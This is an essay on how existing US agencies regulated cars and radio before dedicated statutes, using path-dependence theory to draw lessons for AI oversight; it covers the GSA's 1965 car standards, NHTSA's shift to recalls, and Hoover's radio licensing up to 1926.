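# Regulating New Technologies Through Existing Agencies Before Dedicated Law: Lasting Effects and Lessons for AI Oversight

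## Existing agencies, new technologies and the idea of path dependence

Regulating a new technology through an existing agency means using the legal powers of a regulator that lawmakers created for some other purpose. Governments have done this with cars, radio, the internet and biotechnology, and since 2023 with artificial intelligence. The alternative is a dedicated statute, a law written specifically for the technology. Such statutes tend to come late, if they come at all. By then officials have spent years deciding how the law classifies the technology, and companies have built their business around those decisions. It is hard to tell whether the early years shape the eventual law or merely come before it. Political scientists have a good deal of theory on the matter, but each technology has only one history to test it on.

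### Where an agency's power comes from

A US federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Congress delegates power by passing a statute that gives the agency responsibility for a subject, such as the safety of medicines or unfair business practices, and limits what the agency may do about it. This is in slight tension with the Constitution, which vests all federal legislative power in Congress, so the Supreme Court asks whether the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Almost any statute passes this test. In *Delegation and Time*, Adler and Walker (2020) counted only two, or perhaps three, statutes that the Court had ever struck down for delegating too much, all of them in the 1930s. Statutes can therefore be very broad, and disputes are usually about whether words that Congress wrote decades ago cover something that nobody in that Congress had seen.

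An agency uses some mix of four tools within its statute: rules, enforcement, guidance and licences. A rule binds everyone it covers, much as a statute does. To make one, officials normally publish a proposal, take and respond to public comments, and issue a final text, which opponents can then challenge in court. The process can take years. In enforcement, the agency investigates a company, accuses it of breaking the law, and then either fights the case or settles it, often through a consent order, in which the company accepts binding duties without a court deciding the case. The order binds only that company, though its competitors' lawyers read it closely. Guidance is a published statement of how the agency intends to apply the law. Officials can issue or withdraw it quickly, and it does not bind as a rule does, which is one reason scholars disagree about governing a young technology this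 way. A licence requires approval in advance. Nobody may run a nuclear reactor, for instance, until the regulator has approved it, so the applicant bears the burden of any delay.

Few agencies hold all four tools in usable form, so how an agency regulates a new technology depends on which ones it has. An agency that can sue but cannot easily write rules will regulate through lawsuits, while one that issues licences will tend to see the technology as something that needs permission. Choosing an agency therefore also means choosing a form of regulation, even if the agency was chosen only because it had spare capacity.

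The text of a statute does not settle how far an agency's existing tools will reach. Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but gave it very little power in order to get the act passed. The commission's officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, judges read the law broadly, and the United States ended up with one of the strongest affirmative-action regimes in the world. Mahoney and Thelen (2010) use this history in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* to argue that whoever enforces a rule has to decide when and how it applies, and that these decisions can make the rule stronger or weaker.

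### Why the old agency comes first

An existing agency already has lawyers, inspectors, a budget and a statute in force, so it can open an investigation immediately. A new law has to pass both houses of Congress and survive a possible veto, and if it creates a new agency, that agency has to hire people before it can act. It is also much easier to block a policy update than to pass one in the American system, as Galvin and Hacker (2020) point out in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, and party polarisation has widened the difference. AI followed the usual pattern. Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies observed in *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* (2023) that federal regulators were "not waiting for new legislation" but extending the authority they had.

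Adler and Walker add that Congress seldom acts even when existing law is visibly failing. When it does, it often acts in a burst after an emergency, which encourages it to delegate broadly first and work out the right response afterwards. They object on democratic grounds that, years later, a broad grant of power becomes the authority for decisions that the enacting Congress never considered and the current one might refuse to approve. They propose that Congress reauthorise regulatory statutes on a regular schedule, in some cases with expiry dates to force a vote. Officials who stretch old statutes while Congress is deadlocked face the same objection in court.

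### What path dependence means

The worry that the first regulator will leave a permanent mark is a claim about path dependence. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) calls a process path dependent when each step in one direction makes it harder to switch to an alternative that was once plausible. This is narrower than the common use of the phrase to mean only that history matters, which is too broad to be much help. Pierson took the idea from economists' work on technologies, where large set-up costs, learning by use, the advantage of doing what others do and the wish to back the eventual winner can all entrench an early leader, even one that is not the best option in the long run. Following the economist Douglass North, he argues that new institutions have much the same features.

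The sociologist James Mahoney's definition, in *Path dependence in historical sociology* (2000), also requires the early event to be contingent, meaning that earlier conditions do not explain it. After that, the sequence continues with something like inertia. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), a post on the Understanding Society blog about Mahoney's argument, uses the example of the Interstate highway programme. The programme favoured cars over rail in the 1950s, and a financially viable passenger railway is now difficult to create in the United States.

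An arrangement can persist without being path-dependent. It may last because it works, or because the interests that first wanted it still hold power, and in either case lawmakers starting afresh would probably build it again. A path-dependent arrangement lasts because it has become hard to leave, and lawmakers starting afresh might well build something different. Lock-in is the strong form of path dependence, in which an arrangement survives although most of those concerned would now choose another. It should not be assumed by default. Mahoney and Thelen note that important strands of the research find lock-in rare, and that institutions which look stable often depend on people working continually to maintain them.

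The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that avoidable bad paths should be rare, since anyone who can see a better option can profit by investing in it. Pierson accepts some of this for markets but very little of it for politics, where a poor agency has no competitor to take its customers. A politician who faces re-election in two years bears the costs of switching while somebody else gets the benefit. Lawmakers also often make laws hard to undo on purpose, because their opponents may win next time. He accepts that a government can sometimes order everyone to switch at once, as Britain did in moving to metric units, but he thinks this much less likely where switching costs are high.

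### The urn

The usual toy model of path dependence is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red and one black ball. At each step, a ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour.

The first draw is a coin toss. Suppose it comes up red, so that the urn holds two reds and one black and the share of red is 2/3. On the next draw red comes up with probability 2/3, which lifts the share to 3/4, and black with probability 1/3, which cuts it to 1/2. The average of the two is (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, exactly where it started. The same holds at every later step. With r red balls among n, the expected share after one more draw is

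$$\frac{r}{n}\cdot\frac{r+1}{n+1}+\frac{n-r}{n}\cdot\frac{r}{n+1}=\frac{r}{n}.$$

So the expected long-run share of red is 2/3 if the first draw is red and 1/3 if it is black, although the two draws are equally likely.

The first draw moved the red share by about 0.17, but later draws move it much less. After a hundred draws the urn holds 102 balls, and one more red ball raises the share by (102 − r)/(102 × 103), where r is the number of red balls already in the urn. That is less than 0.01 whatever the mixture. Even so, black ends up with the larger share in a quarter of the runs that begin with red.

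The urn model reasonably illustrates why a decision made when nobody is paying attention can matter more than a fierce debate twenty years later. It represents institutions poorly in several other ways, and Page (2006) identified the most awkward one in *Path Dependence*. Pierson presents the urn as a demonstration that sequence is crucial, but three reds followed by a black leave the same urn as a black followed by three reds, and the two sequences are equally likely (one in twenty each). Early draws change the odds of later ones, but the urn's contents depend only on how many of each color have been drawn. In law, the order plausibly does matter. An agency's interpretation of a new statute differs from one that officials improvised under an old statute and Congress later copied into a new one, and the urn cannot represent that difference.

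Officials and lobbyists don't act at random, like draws from an urn, but choose with some idea of where their choices lead. Each ball in the urn also counts equally, whereas one act of Congress can outweigh a hundred guidance documents or undo the earlier decisions altogether. Page describes a "balancing" urn, in which each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, so the mix always settles near half and half however it starts. Something similar may happen in politics when one side's victories rouse the other side to organise.

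Page also describes a variant in which both colours reinforce themselves, but one does so much more strongly and takes over in every run. So self-reinforcement alone does not show that an early event decided the outcome.

### How a law's effects change while its text stays

Regulation rarely stays the same in the years before a dedicated statute, even when legislators do nothing. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in their *Introduction* to a volume on the political economies of rich democracies, criticized scholars for tending to treat real changes as minor adjustments. Mahoney and Thelen build on Streeck and Thelen's vocabulary for gradual change, and three of its terms apply here.

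Conversion occurs when people turn an existing rule to a new purpose without rewriting it. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) illustrates this with the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which Congress passed to break up business trusts that acted "in restraint of trade". Corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organising restrained trade too. Repurposing, in which an existing agency applies its legal powers to a technology they were not written for, is conversion by officials. Layering means adding new rules to old ones that remain in force. If a government gives parents vouchers for private schools and leaves neighbourhood schools formally untouched, the vouchers may still, over time, disrupt those schools' enrolment and funding. Drift occurs when a rule's effects change because the rule is not updated as circumstances change. The US minimum wage is not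 linked to inflation, so it buys less each year, and anyone who wants it lower need only block an increase.

Drift matters for judging repurposing because it is what happens if officials decline to repurpose old statutes and wait for Congress instead. When nobody applies an old statute to a new technology, the statute covers a shrinking part of the activity it was meant to govern. Galvin and Hacker find that in US labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance, those who lose from drift organise and, because the old policy stays in place, build workarounds that create new problems.

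Mahoney and Thelen also predict that conversion will occur only where rules leave officials discretion and opponents are too weak to veto the new reading, while strong vetoes favour layering and drift. Repurposing may still be feasible in the United States, despite its many vetoes, because these are probably strongest over the text of statutes and weaker over what an agency does with the text. If so, repurposing should be easy to begin and easy to reverse, since a court or the next administration can overturn a reading without a vote in Congress.

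### Channels, and three questions for any case

The first agency to regulate a technology could have lasting effects through law, staff, companies or Congress. The legal effects begin with classification. Once officials decide that a drone is an aircraft, aircraft law applies to it, and each later case cites the earlier ones. Page treats judicial precedent as a real instance of early path dependence, but one that only biases later outcomes, since judges can and do overturn old decisions. Staff matter because expertise is slow to build. After ten years, the people who understand the technology work at the first agency, and any rival has to start from nothing.

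Companies also adapt by setting up compliance departments and designing products to fit the categories. They sometimes gain from grandfathering, the exemption of products or firms already on the market from new requirements. A firm may end up defending a decision it originally fought. The remaining channel is congressional committees, which oversee particular agencies and are the first to consider bills in their field. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, for example, oversees the federal regulators of telecommunications, consumer protection and medicines. Its members have a reason to keep a new subject with an agency they already supervise. The path-dependence literature develops this channel less than the others. Pierson's closest argument is that people who hold authority can use it to write rules that enlarge it.

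Early choices can also provoke a reaction against them. Mahoney distinguishes self-reinforcing sequences from reactive ones, in which each event triggers the next without repeating it. For example, a regulator may fail so publicly that lawmakers write the new statute to reject its approach. The regulator's early choices have then influenced the law, even though its own arrangement is gone.

Testing whether an early agency determined the later form of oversight requires asking what carried over, through which channel, and whether it would have happened anyway.

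A carry-over is a rule, category, office or privilege from the period of repurposing that survives into later law. It must be specific enough to identify in both the earlier practice and the later statute, so a general similarity does not count. Identifying the channel through which it survived helps avoid mistaking coincidence for path dependence. If a category survives but no court relied on it, no firm built on it and no official defended it, it may have survived simply because it was sensible.

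The hardest part is establishing what would have happened if a different agency had been chosen first. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, a paper on case-study method, defines a critical event as one that is both contingent and causally important for the outcome, and an early choice of agency can fail on either count. The expertise that led a president to pick an agency may lead Congress to pick it again, in which case the first choice did not cause the second. Or the first choice may affect how regulation develops but not where it ends up. Page gives the example of the westward expansion of the United States, where the California gold strike affected which regions filled up first, but people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California without it. Mathematically, a system's long-run behaviour does not depend on where it began if it has a fixed, finite set of states, the rules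 for moving between them never change, and every state is reachable from every other. Congress can repeal any statute, so the last condition arguably holds for regulation. Page allows that the long run may be too long for this to be a useful prediction, and a legal category that lasts forty years is worth explaining even if it is not permanent.

Nobody can rerun history to test for path dependence, but three kinds of evidence can help. First, the record may show that lawmakers seriously considered an alternative at the time and came close to adopting it. Second, another country may have met the same technology with a different first regulator and reached a different outcome, which makes the European Union and the United Kingdom useful comparisons. Third, one of the channels through which the early choice had lasting effects may have closed, because a court threw out the precedent or the agency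 lost its staff, and we can see whether the arrangement survived.

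## Automobiles: state licensing, federal purchasing rules and the 1966 safety act

Americans drove cars for more than sixty years before Congress passed a law on how safe new cars had to be. No single existing agency was put in charge of cars during that time. State governments, city police, judges, a federal laboratory, a railway commission and finally the federal government's purchasing office each dealt with a part of the problem. The case therefore only partly fits the idea that a first regulator shapes a later statute. It does include one short, late period when an existing agency was repurposed, and the results can be traced almost rule by rule in the first federal standards.

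### Who governed cars before 1966

New York began registering cars in 1901, and within a few years states were licensing drivers too. Registration helped police identify the owner of a car that had hit someone, and licensing let the state revoke the driver's licence afterwards. Neither had much to do with how cars were built. In *Policing the Open Road* (2019), the legal historian Sarah Seo argues that traffic enforcement brought the police into ordinary people's lives, and that judges gave officers wide discretion to stop and search drivers. Peter Norton's *Fighting Traffic* (2008) describes an attempt to regulate the car itself in Cincinnati, where campaigners in 1923 forced a vote on requiring every car to carry a device that would limit it to 25 miles per hour. The local motor trade organised against the measure and voters rejected it.

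Judges came closer to regulating the product. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held Buick liable to a man hurt when a wheel with defective wooden spokes collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick. Manufacturers were therefore liable for defects, but not for injuries to people inside a car that crashed without being defective. The companies argued that drivers caused accidents, so a car needed to be safe only in normal use. According to *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978), the public, the safety movement and the courts accepted this argument uncritically.

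The federal government mostly gave advice. As Commerce Secretary, Herbert Hoover held privately funded national safety conferences in 1924 and 1926, which produced a model vehicle code for states to adopt. The 1924 conference made 26 recommendations on safe design and three on regulating design, according to a National Safety Council statement in the Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024), a history of the federal role in road safety. These recommendations were not binding. The National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory with no power over manufacturers, tested brakes and headlights during a decade when, according to Vinsel's *Virtue via Association* (2016), it greatly expanded its activities. Vinsel's later book, *Moving Violations*, argues more broadly that car regulation encouraged innovation by bringing technical experts together, according to a summary on the Legal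 History Blog (2020).

Congress also gave the Interstate Commerce Commission, which it had created to regulate railways, power over the safety of interstate trucks and buses in 1935. It did this by statute rather than relying on the commission's existing powers. In 1939 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition, reported on how manufacturers treated their dealers. Congress had ordered that inquiry by a special resolution, and it had little to do with safety. By 1965 Senator Abraham Ribicoff could count 16 federal agencies with some part in traffic safety, but none of them could tell a manufacturer how to build a private car.

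### The purchasing office writes the first standards

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys and manages supplies for the federal government, had been able to set specifications for the cars it bought since 1949, but it had asked only for accessories that manufacturers already sold. Kenneth Roberts, an Alabama congressman who had held hearings on car safety since 1956, wanted the agency to go further. The House passed his bill in 1959 and 1962, but it died in the Senate both times. According to Ralph Nader, whose account the Federal Highway Administration's history repeats, the bill finally passed because Roberts agreed to support a Senate chairman's bill on medical care for commercial fishermen.

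Public Law 88-515 (1964) barred the federal government from buying passenger vehicles without the safety devices that the GSA required, and gave the GSA a year to publish standards for them. This was a fairly pure case of repurposing, because the government used its power as a buyer in place of a power to regulate the industry. The GSA published 17 requirements on 30 June 1965, including seat-belt anchorages, padded dashboards, impact-absorbing steering columns, dual brakes, a standard order of positions for automatic gear levers, and an outside mirror.

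Nader, then a young lawyer who had worked as a Labor Department consultant, thought the manufacturers had won. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), he wrote that the GSA had let company engineers keep commenting on the final draft until it went to the printers, and that the published standards were weaker than the preliminary ones. In his view, the government had endorsed existing optional equipment and avoided the harder question of the car's structure.

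In February 1966 Howard Pyle, president of the National Safety Council, told Ribicoff's subcommittee that the 1964 law made further legislation on vehicle design unnecessary, since the GSA's standards were already changing all cars. Ribicoff flatly disagreed. A partial measure by an existing agency can delay a statute in this way, but the delay here was short. In March General Motors' president apologised to the subcommittee on national television for the company's use of private detectives against Nader. The House passed the safety bill by 371 votes to none, according to the University of Delaware Library, and President Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966. The 1964 law's ban on federal purchases of cars without the GSA's devices took effect on 28 September, so Congress had replaced the purchasing rules as the main federal standard before they were legally binding on any order.

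The text of the GSA's purchasing standards lasted much longer. The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* gave the Secretary of Commerce until 31 January 1967, less than five months, to issue initial standards "based upon existing safety standards". Officials published proposals in early December and final rules on 3 February. They worked mainly from the GSA's standards and a list drawn up by the manufacturers.

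Bunch and Kubacki give an origin for each of the 22 original passenger-car standards. Sixteen came wholly or partly from GSA standards. Two came from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), a professional body close to the industry, one from the American Standards Association and one from what manufacturers were already doing. The rule on seat-belt assemblies came from Commerce Department regulations. Only the standard on wheel nuts and discs had no earlier model, and it was also the only one the industry disliked. Their account calls for some caution because they relied heavily on a consultant who had monitored the standards for the manufacturers' association until 1977.

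Most of the 22 standards are still in force. An incomplete list in the *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) Guide* from NTEA, a truck-equipment trade association, shows nine in force under their original numbers in October 2014. Of the other thirteen, the regulator has repealed two, the wheel-nut rule and one on reflecting surfaces. Officials have rewritten many of the others, so in several cases only the category has survived. The steering-column requirement stayed the same, at least at first. Officials had little time, so they rewrote the GSA's version, which limited the force on a driver's chest to 2,500 pounds at an impact of 15 miles per hour. In 1970 they proposed raising the speed to 20 miles per hour and cutting the permitted force, but dropped the proposal after every manufacturer objected.

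This carry-over was real, and it depended on a trade over fishermen's medical care. It is less clear that the GSA changed the result. General Motors was already fitting steering columns that met the new standard, the industry had standardised its gear-lever positions, and every production car had the required wipers and door latches. If Roberts's bill had failed a third time, officials with the same deadline would probably have used the manufacturers' list and the engineers' standards to write something similar. Congress's instruction to start from existing standards mattered more.

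### What the act kept and what it replaced

States still licensed drivers, wrote traffic law and policed the roads after the 1966 safety act. The Highway Safety Act, a companion law that Congress passed on the same day, required each state to run a road-safety programme that met federal standards. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *National Highway Safety Standards* reproduces the first 13 standards, issued in June 1967.

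The 1966 act made the federal government responsible for safety standards for new vehicles. A federal standard preempts, or displaces, any different state standard for the same aspect of a car's performance. The act also barred the Interstate Commerce Commission from keeping truck-safety rules that differed from the new standards, although the commission could set stricter rules for trucks already in use. Courts could still hold manufacturers liable under common law even if they met federal standards, but in 2000 the Supreme Court held that a federal airbag rule preempted some of these claims.

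The manufacturers wanted the federal government to work through the Vehicle Equipment Safety Commission, a joint body of the states. Michigan's governor, George Romney, wanted the states to have a major part in writing standards and the final say in enforcing them. The Justice Department objected that the industry's plan would let manufacturers decide when to introduce new safety devices, and Johnson said the alternative to federal standards was "50 different standards for 50 different states". Congress required only that the Secretary consult the commission, and the states, which had been the first to regulate cars, lost control of their design.

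The states would probably have ended up regulating drivers whoever had moved first, because the Constitution already left policing and most everyday law to them. Path dependence may therefore have played only a limited part in their keeping that role, although by 1966 every state had an office full of driver records and Washington had nothing comparable. Britain's experience also suggests that the early arrangement was not binding in itself. Local councils there issued driving licences from 1903, and central government later moved the work to a single office in Swansea.

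The GSA also kept its power to set standards for the cars it bought, but it had little left to do with it. PolicyRisk's *Title 40, §17102* shows that the 1964 provision was still in the US Code in April 2026, and the 1966 act let any government demand higher standards for the vehicles it buys. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that the GSA "again" write advanced standards for government cars, so that the regulator could learn from them before applying them to everyone. The GSA had evidently stopped writing such standards once another agency became responsible for vehicle safety.

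### Did the act save lives?

The National Safety Council recorded 11.4 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1940. The rate fell to 5.3 by 1962, then rose to 5.7 by 1964. The federal figure for 2023, which uses a slightly narrower definition of a traffic death, was 1.26.

The rate fell from 5.7 in 1964 to 1.26 in 2023, or about 2.5 per cent a year. It had already halved between 1940 and 1964, falling by about 2.8 per cent a year. Had that earlier trend continued, the 2023 rate would have been about 1.0, so the fall since 1964 does not by itself show that the act succeeded.

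Deaths per head of population barely changed while the mileage rate was halving, going from 26.1 per 100,000 people in 1940 to 24.9 in 1964. By 2023 the figure was about 12. Nader said the mileage rate gave an illusion of progress, because people were driving further each year and were as likely as ever to die on the road in any given year. The Council's statistician replied, also correctly, that the mileage rate measured deaths against exposure to danger.

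Neither series isolates the effect of federal standards, because roads, medical care, drink-driving laws and driving habits changed in the same decades. Federal and state effects are also hard to separate for seat belts, because federal rules put belts in cars and state laws, starting in 1984, required people to wear them. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) reports that the regulator's own research attributes much of the fall to factors other than safety technology.

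### From rules to recalls

The new regulator, which became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 1970, was supposed to write rules that forced manufacturers to develop safety technology they would not otherwise have pursued. Its admirers contrasted it with older agencies that worked case by case. Congress added a power over recalls of defective cars almost as an afterthought. Yet by NHTSA's own account, no major new standard for cars took effect between 1974 and 1986, while the number of vehicles recalled grew from about 15 million in 1966–70 to more than 39 million in 1976–80.

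In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Mashaw and Harfst argue that "legal culture", rather than industry pressure, caused NHTSA's shift from rulemaking to recalls. They describe American law as suspicious of general commands issued in advance and comfortable with punishing harm afterwards. NHTSA lost six of the ten rulemaking cases that courts decided between 1968 and 1978, including those on its most ambitious rules, for passive restraints and antilock brakes. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practicable, which was hard to supply when the rule was meant to bring that technology into use. In recall cases, the same courts let NHTSA prove a defect by showing that a safety-related part had failed more than a trivial number of times, even if nobody had been hurt.

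The dates support this only partly. Four of the six defeats came by 1974, before the rulemaking stopped. But NHTSA had also won three cases by then, and four losses in seven do not seem enough to stop an agency from issuing rules. The recall victories that Mashaw and Harfst cite began in 1975, too late to have caused the rulemaking to stop, though they help explain why recalls kept growing.

Voters had a good deal of influence on auto safety regulation. After the 1972 ruling on passive restraints, the main device left in the rule was an interlock that stopped a car from starting until its occupants buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned it in 1974, although its supporters thought it might save ten thousand lives a year. The same law made manufacturers pay for recall repairs. To explain why there was little rulemaking from about 1986 to 2002, Mashaw and Harfst list White House review,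 uninterested appointees and John Dingell, the Michigan congressman who controlled the House Energy and Commerce Committee and blocked attempts to revive rulemaking. They count all of this as legal culture, which they define to include signals from all three branches of government, and that definition is so broad that their explanation is hard to disprove.

The supply of ready-made rules probably mattered as well. In 1967 officials could draw on standards that manufacturers already understood and largely met. Of the ten standards that followed between 1969 and 1971, Bunch and Kubacki trace five to NHTSA's own thinking, and the industry thought four of the ten were doubtful or a nuisance. The burst of early rules is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how well the agency could write new ones. When rulemaking picked up again around 2000, NHTSA mostly required technologies that manufacturers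 were already fitting or planning to fit. The first standards came about in a similar way, so the few years when the agency pushed manufacturers to develop new technology look like the exception.

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese disputed this account, telling a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the data did not support the claim that rules had slowed and recalls had surged. Others, using figures for the whole federal government, have questioned whether court review slows rulemaking much. Mashaw and Harfst reply that counting court cases ignores what the rules required. This seems right for NHTSA, because manufacturers had no reason to sue over rules they already met.

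The benefit of the recalls is uncertain. A 2008 federal survey attributed only 2.4 per cent of accidents to vehicle failure. McDonald (2009), in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?*, wrote that nobody knew whether the programme's benefits justified its costs. Mashaw and Harfst cite one econometric study, which found that recalling a model cut its accidents by about ten per cent on average. Whatever the benefit, Congress had written a dedicated statute with rulemaking as its main tool, but within a decade the agency was working mostly case by case.

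### When the car is also the driver

A self-driving car is both a vehicle, which the federal government regulates, and its own driver, which the states would normally regulate. Congress tried to settle who should regulate these cars with two bills in 2017, the SELF DRIVE Act in the House and the AV START Act in the Senate. Both would have set up a federal framework for judging the cars' safety and preempted some state rules on their design, construction and performance. The House passed its bill, but the Senate never voted on its own, and neither became law. In *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer blame the delay on safety advocates, unions, trial lawyers and insurers, and argue that it cost lives. They are right that there was still no national framework nine years later. The number of lives lost depends on how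 quickly companies could have deployed safe cars under the bills, which Frazier and Thierer do not estimate.

NHTSA still uses the 1966 act. By 2017 it was issuing policy statements on automated vehicles that it described as non-binding but thought it could enforce through recalls, and Mashaw and Harfst expected this to be its next legal fight. Recalls have suited software rather well, since a recall can require a company to fix the behaviour of a whole fleet. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of cars in 2026 after some drove through construction zones at speed.

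The old standards are the larger obstacle, because their authors assumed a human driver. NHTSA can grant temporary exemptions, and on 30 July 2026 it gave the first commercial one for a driverless car to Zoox. The exemption lasts two years and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. The agency also plans to change the standards themselves, and Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) lists the subjects. Seven of them were in the original set:

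| Subject | GSA requirement of 1965 | Original federal standard | Plan for driverless cars, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Dual operation | 105 | Drop the manual pedal |
| Gear lever | Standard order of positions | 102 | Drop the shifter |
| Wipers | Sweep design | 104 | Drop |
| Defrosters | None (taken from SAE) | 103 | Drop |
| Controls | Recessed instruments and controls | 101 | Update |
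| Lighting | Four-way flasher, backup lights | 108 | Update |
| Mirrors | Outside rear-view mirror | 111 | Update |

Sixty years on, officials are still working through categories that mostly began as federal purchasing requirements for government cars. This is a modest drawback, since NHTSA can amend its own rules without going back to Congress. The agency has also entered a three-year partnership with a consortium linked to SAE, whose standards it borrowed in 1967, to help develop a national standard for automated vehicles. Reason is concerned that the rules could favour Zoox as an early entrant, because NHTSA has said its oversight will "evolve as Zoox's technology advances".

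NHTSA also wants to regulate more than hardware. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg in July 2026, in an interview carried by Claims Journal, that the agency planned to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them before the end of President Trump's term. That amounts to a federal driving test, although states have examined drivers for about a century. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that states were writing their own rules for driverless trucks in August 2026, amid public wariness and some litigation. The same month, the American Trucking Associations backed the Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act, a bill in Congress meant to keep vehicle safety rules the same in every state (Guthrie, 2026, *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations*).

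## Radio: a law for wireless telegraphy applied to broadcasting

Radio, unlike the car, had a single federal regulator from the beginning. When Americans started buying receivers in the early 1920s, the Commerce Department had been licensing radio stations for almost a decade under a law that Congress had written with ships in mind. Officials extended that law to broadcasting for about five years, until a court and the Justice Department told them they could not. Within months, Congress passed a dedicated statute, much of which still governs American broadcasting.

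### A licence under the 1912 act

The U.S. Congress (1912) passed the Radio Act four months after the *Titanic* sank. The act was largely about ships, which exchanged coded messages with other ships and with stations on shore. Every station had to stop sending when it heard a distress call, and some commercial stations near naval ones had to stay silent for the first quarter of each hour. The act made it a crime for operators to divulge a message to anyone but the addressee, a rule that doesn't suit broadcasts meant for everyone. The Department of Commerce and Labor's *Regulations Governing Radio Communication* (1912) addressed the owners of "wireless telegraphy" apparatus. But Congress had defined radio communication to include telephony without wires, so the act also covered stations that broadcast speech and music.

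The 1912 act required a licence from the Secretary of Commerce to transmit across state lines. The licence was free and "revocable for cause", and only citizens and American companies could hold one. It listed the station's owner, location, authorised wavelengths and hours of operation. The act gave the Secretary no test for deciding who should get a licence, because at the time there seemed to be room on the air for everyone.

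A transmitter's frequency is the number of times a second its waves repeat. Dividing the speed of light by the frequency gives the wavelength, so a wavelength of 360 metres corresponds to about 833 kilohertz (thousands of cycles a second). A receiver selects a station by tuning to its frequency. If two stations in range use the same frequency, the listener hears both at once, and if their frequencies differ slightly, the set also produces a whistle whose pitch is the difference between them. An official can prevent this by separating the stations by frequency, distance or hours of operation, or by limiting their power. The 1912 act mentioned all of these matters but was much less clear about who had the power to decide them.

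### Hoover's voluntary system

Regular broadcasting began in Pittsburgh in November 1920. In September 1921 the Commerce Department made broadcasting a separate class of licence and at first put every such station on 360 metres. *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett, 1990) reproduces a count of three stations that September and 576 by the end of 1922. More than 500 stations were therefore taking turns on one frequency, and Hazlett points out that the department partly caused the interference of those years.

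Herbert Hoover, the Commerce Secretary, responded by refusing licences. Intercity Radio, a wireless telegraph company, took him to court, and in February 1923 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled largely against him. According to a later summary in vLex's *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co* (1923), the Secretary could not deny a licence but could assign the frequency. Congress had given him no standard for choosing between applicants, so he had to license them all.

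Hoover relied on consent for the rest. He held a national radio conference each year from 1922 to 1925, attended mainly by broadcasters and manufacturers, and used the results to justify decisions the act did not clearly support. In 1923 he widened the broadcast band to about 70 channels. Large companies such as AT&T and RCA got the clearest channels, while many nonprofit stations got worse ones. The department also revoked the licences of stations that did not broadcast regularly. When the new channels filled up, he made stations share hours and processed applications slowly. Eventually he agreed to the broadcasters' request to issue no more licences, although the appeals court had ruled that he could not refuse them.

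Anyone who wanted to broadcast then had to buy a station. The *Chicago Tribune* had bought one for $50,000 in 1924. In January 1926 the Chicago Federation of Labor asked for a free licence, and the department replied that every channel was taken. Morris Ernst, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, told Congress that the federation faced a market price of $250,000. AT&T sold its New York station to RCA in September 1926 for $1 million, of which $800,000 was for the frequency.

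The department knew about this trade and made it easier. Its solicitor, Stephen Davis, told a Senate hearing in January 1926 that the licence "ran to the station rather than to the individual" (quoted in Moss and Fein, *Radio Regulation Revisited*, 2003). A buyer of the equipment could therefore expect to keep the wavelength. Davis added that licences lasted only ninety days and that nobody had an absolute right to transfer one.

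Hoover had wanted a statute since the early 1920s, and three bills passed one house of Congress and died after 1923. In his memoirs he blamed the success of his voluntary system, recalling that committee members told him "it is working well, so why bother?" The purchasing standards for government cars gave opponents of the 1966 safety act a similar argument, but it delayed that act by a few months. Hoover's system probably delayed radio legislation by years, although the two houses also disagreed about who should control licences.

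### The breakdown of 1926

Zenith, a Chicago radio manufacturer, challenged the department's authority by broadcasting on a wavelength it had not been assigned. The government prosecuted, and the charges before District Judge Wilkerson included a transmission from Mount Prospect, Illinois, to Seattle on 19 December 1925. In April 1926 the court ruled for Zenith and held that the Secretary had no discretion over wavelengths or hours either. This contradicted the Intercity ruling, and an appeal might have settled the matter, but Hoover asked the Justice Department for its opinion instead.

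William Donovan, the acting attorney general, replied on 8 July 1926 and went through the 1912 act provision by provision. He found that:

- The Secretary had to license anyone who applied.
- Each station had to name a normal wavelength, but another regulation let it use any other wavelength up to 600 metres or above 1,600. The whole broadcast band lay below 600 metres, so a station could move anywhere in it.
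- The only limits on hours were the ones protecting government stations.
- On power, the act merely told stations to use the minimum energy necessary, and the Secretary could not fix that amount in advance.
- Nothing in the act allowed licences of limited duration, so the ninety-day term had no legal basis.

This was a fair reading, but others were possible, because the act also said that a licence should state the station's wavelengths "for the prevention of interference". Donovan advised Hoover to seek new legislation.

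Stations then moved to better frequencies, raised their power and set their own hours. Hazlett quotes a December 1926 press report of about 75 new stations since July and about as many that had changed wavelength. In *Documents of American Broadcasting*, Kahn (1984) puts the number of new stations at about 200. Both figures may be right, since new stations could have kept opening into 1927.

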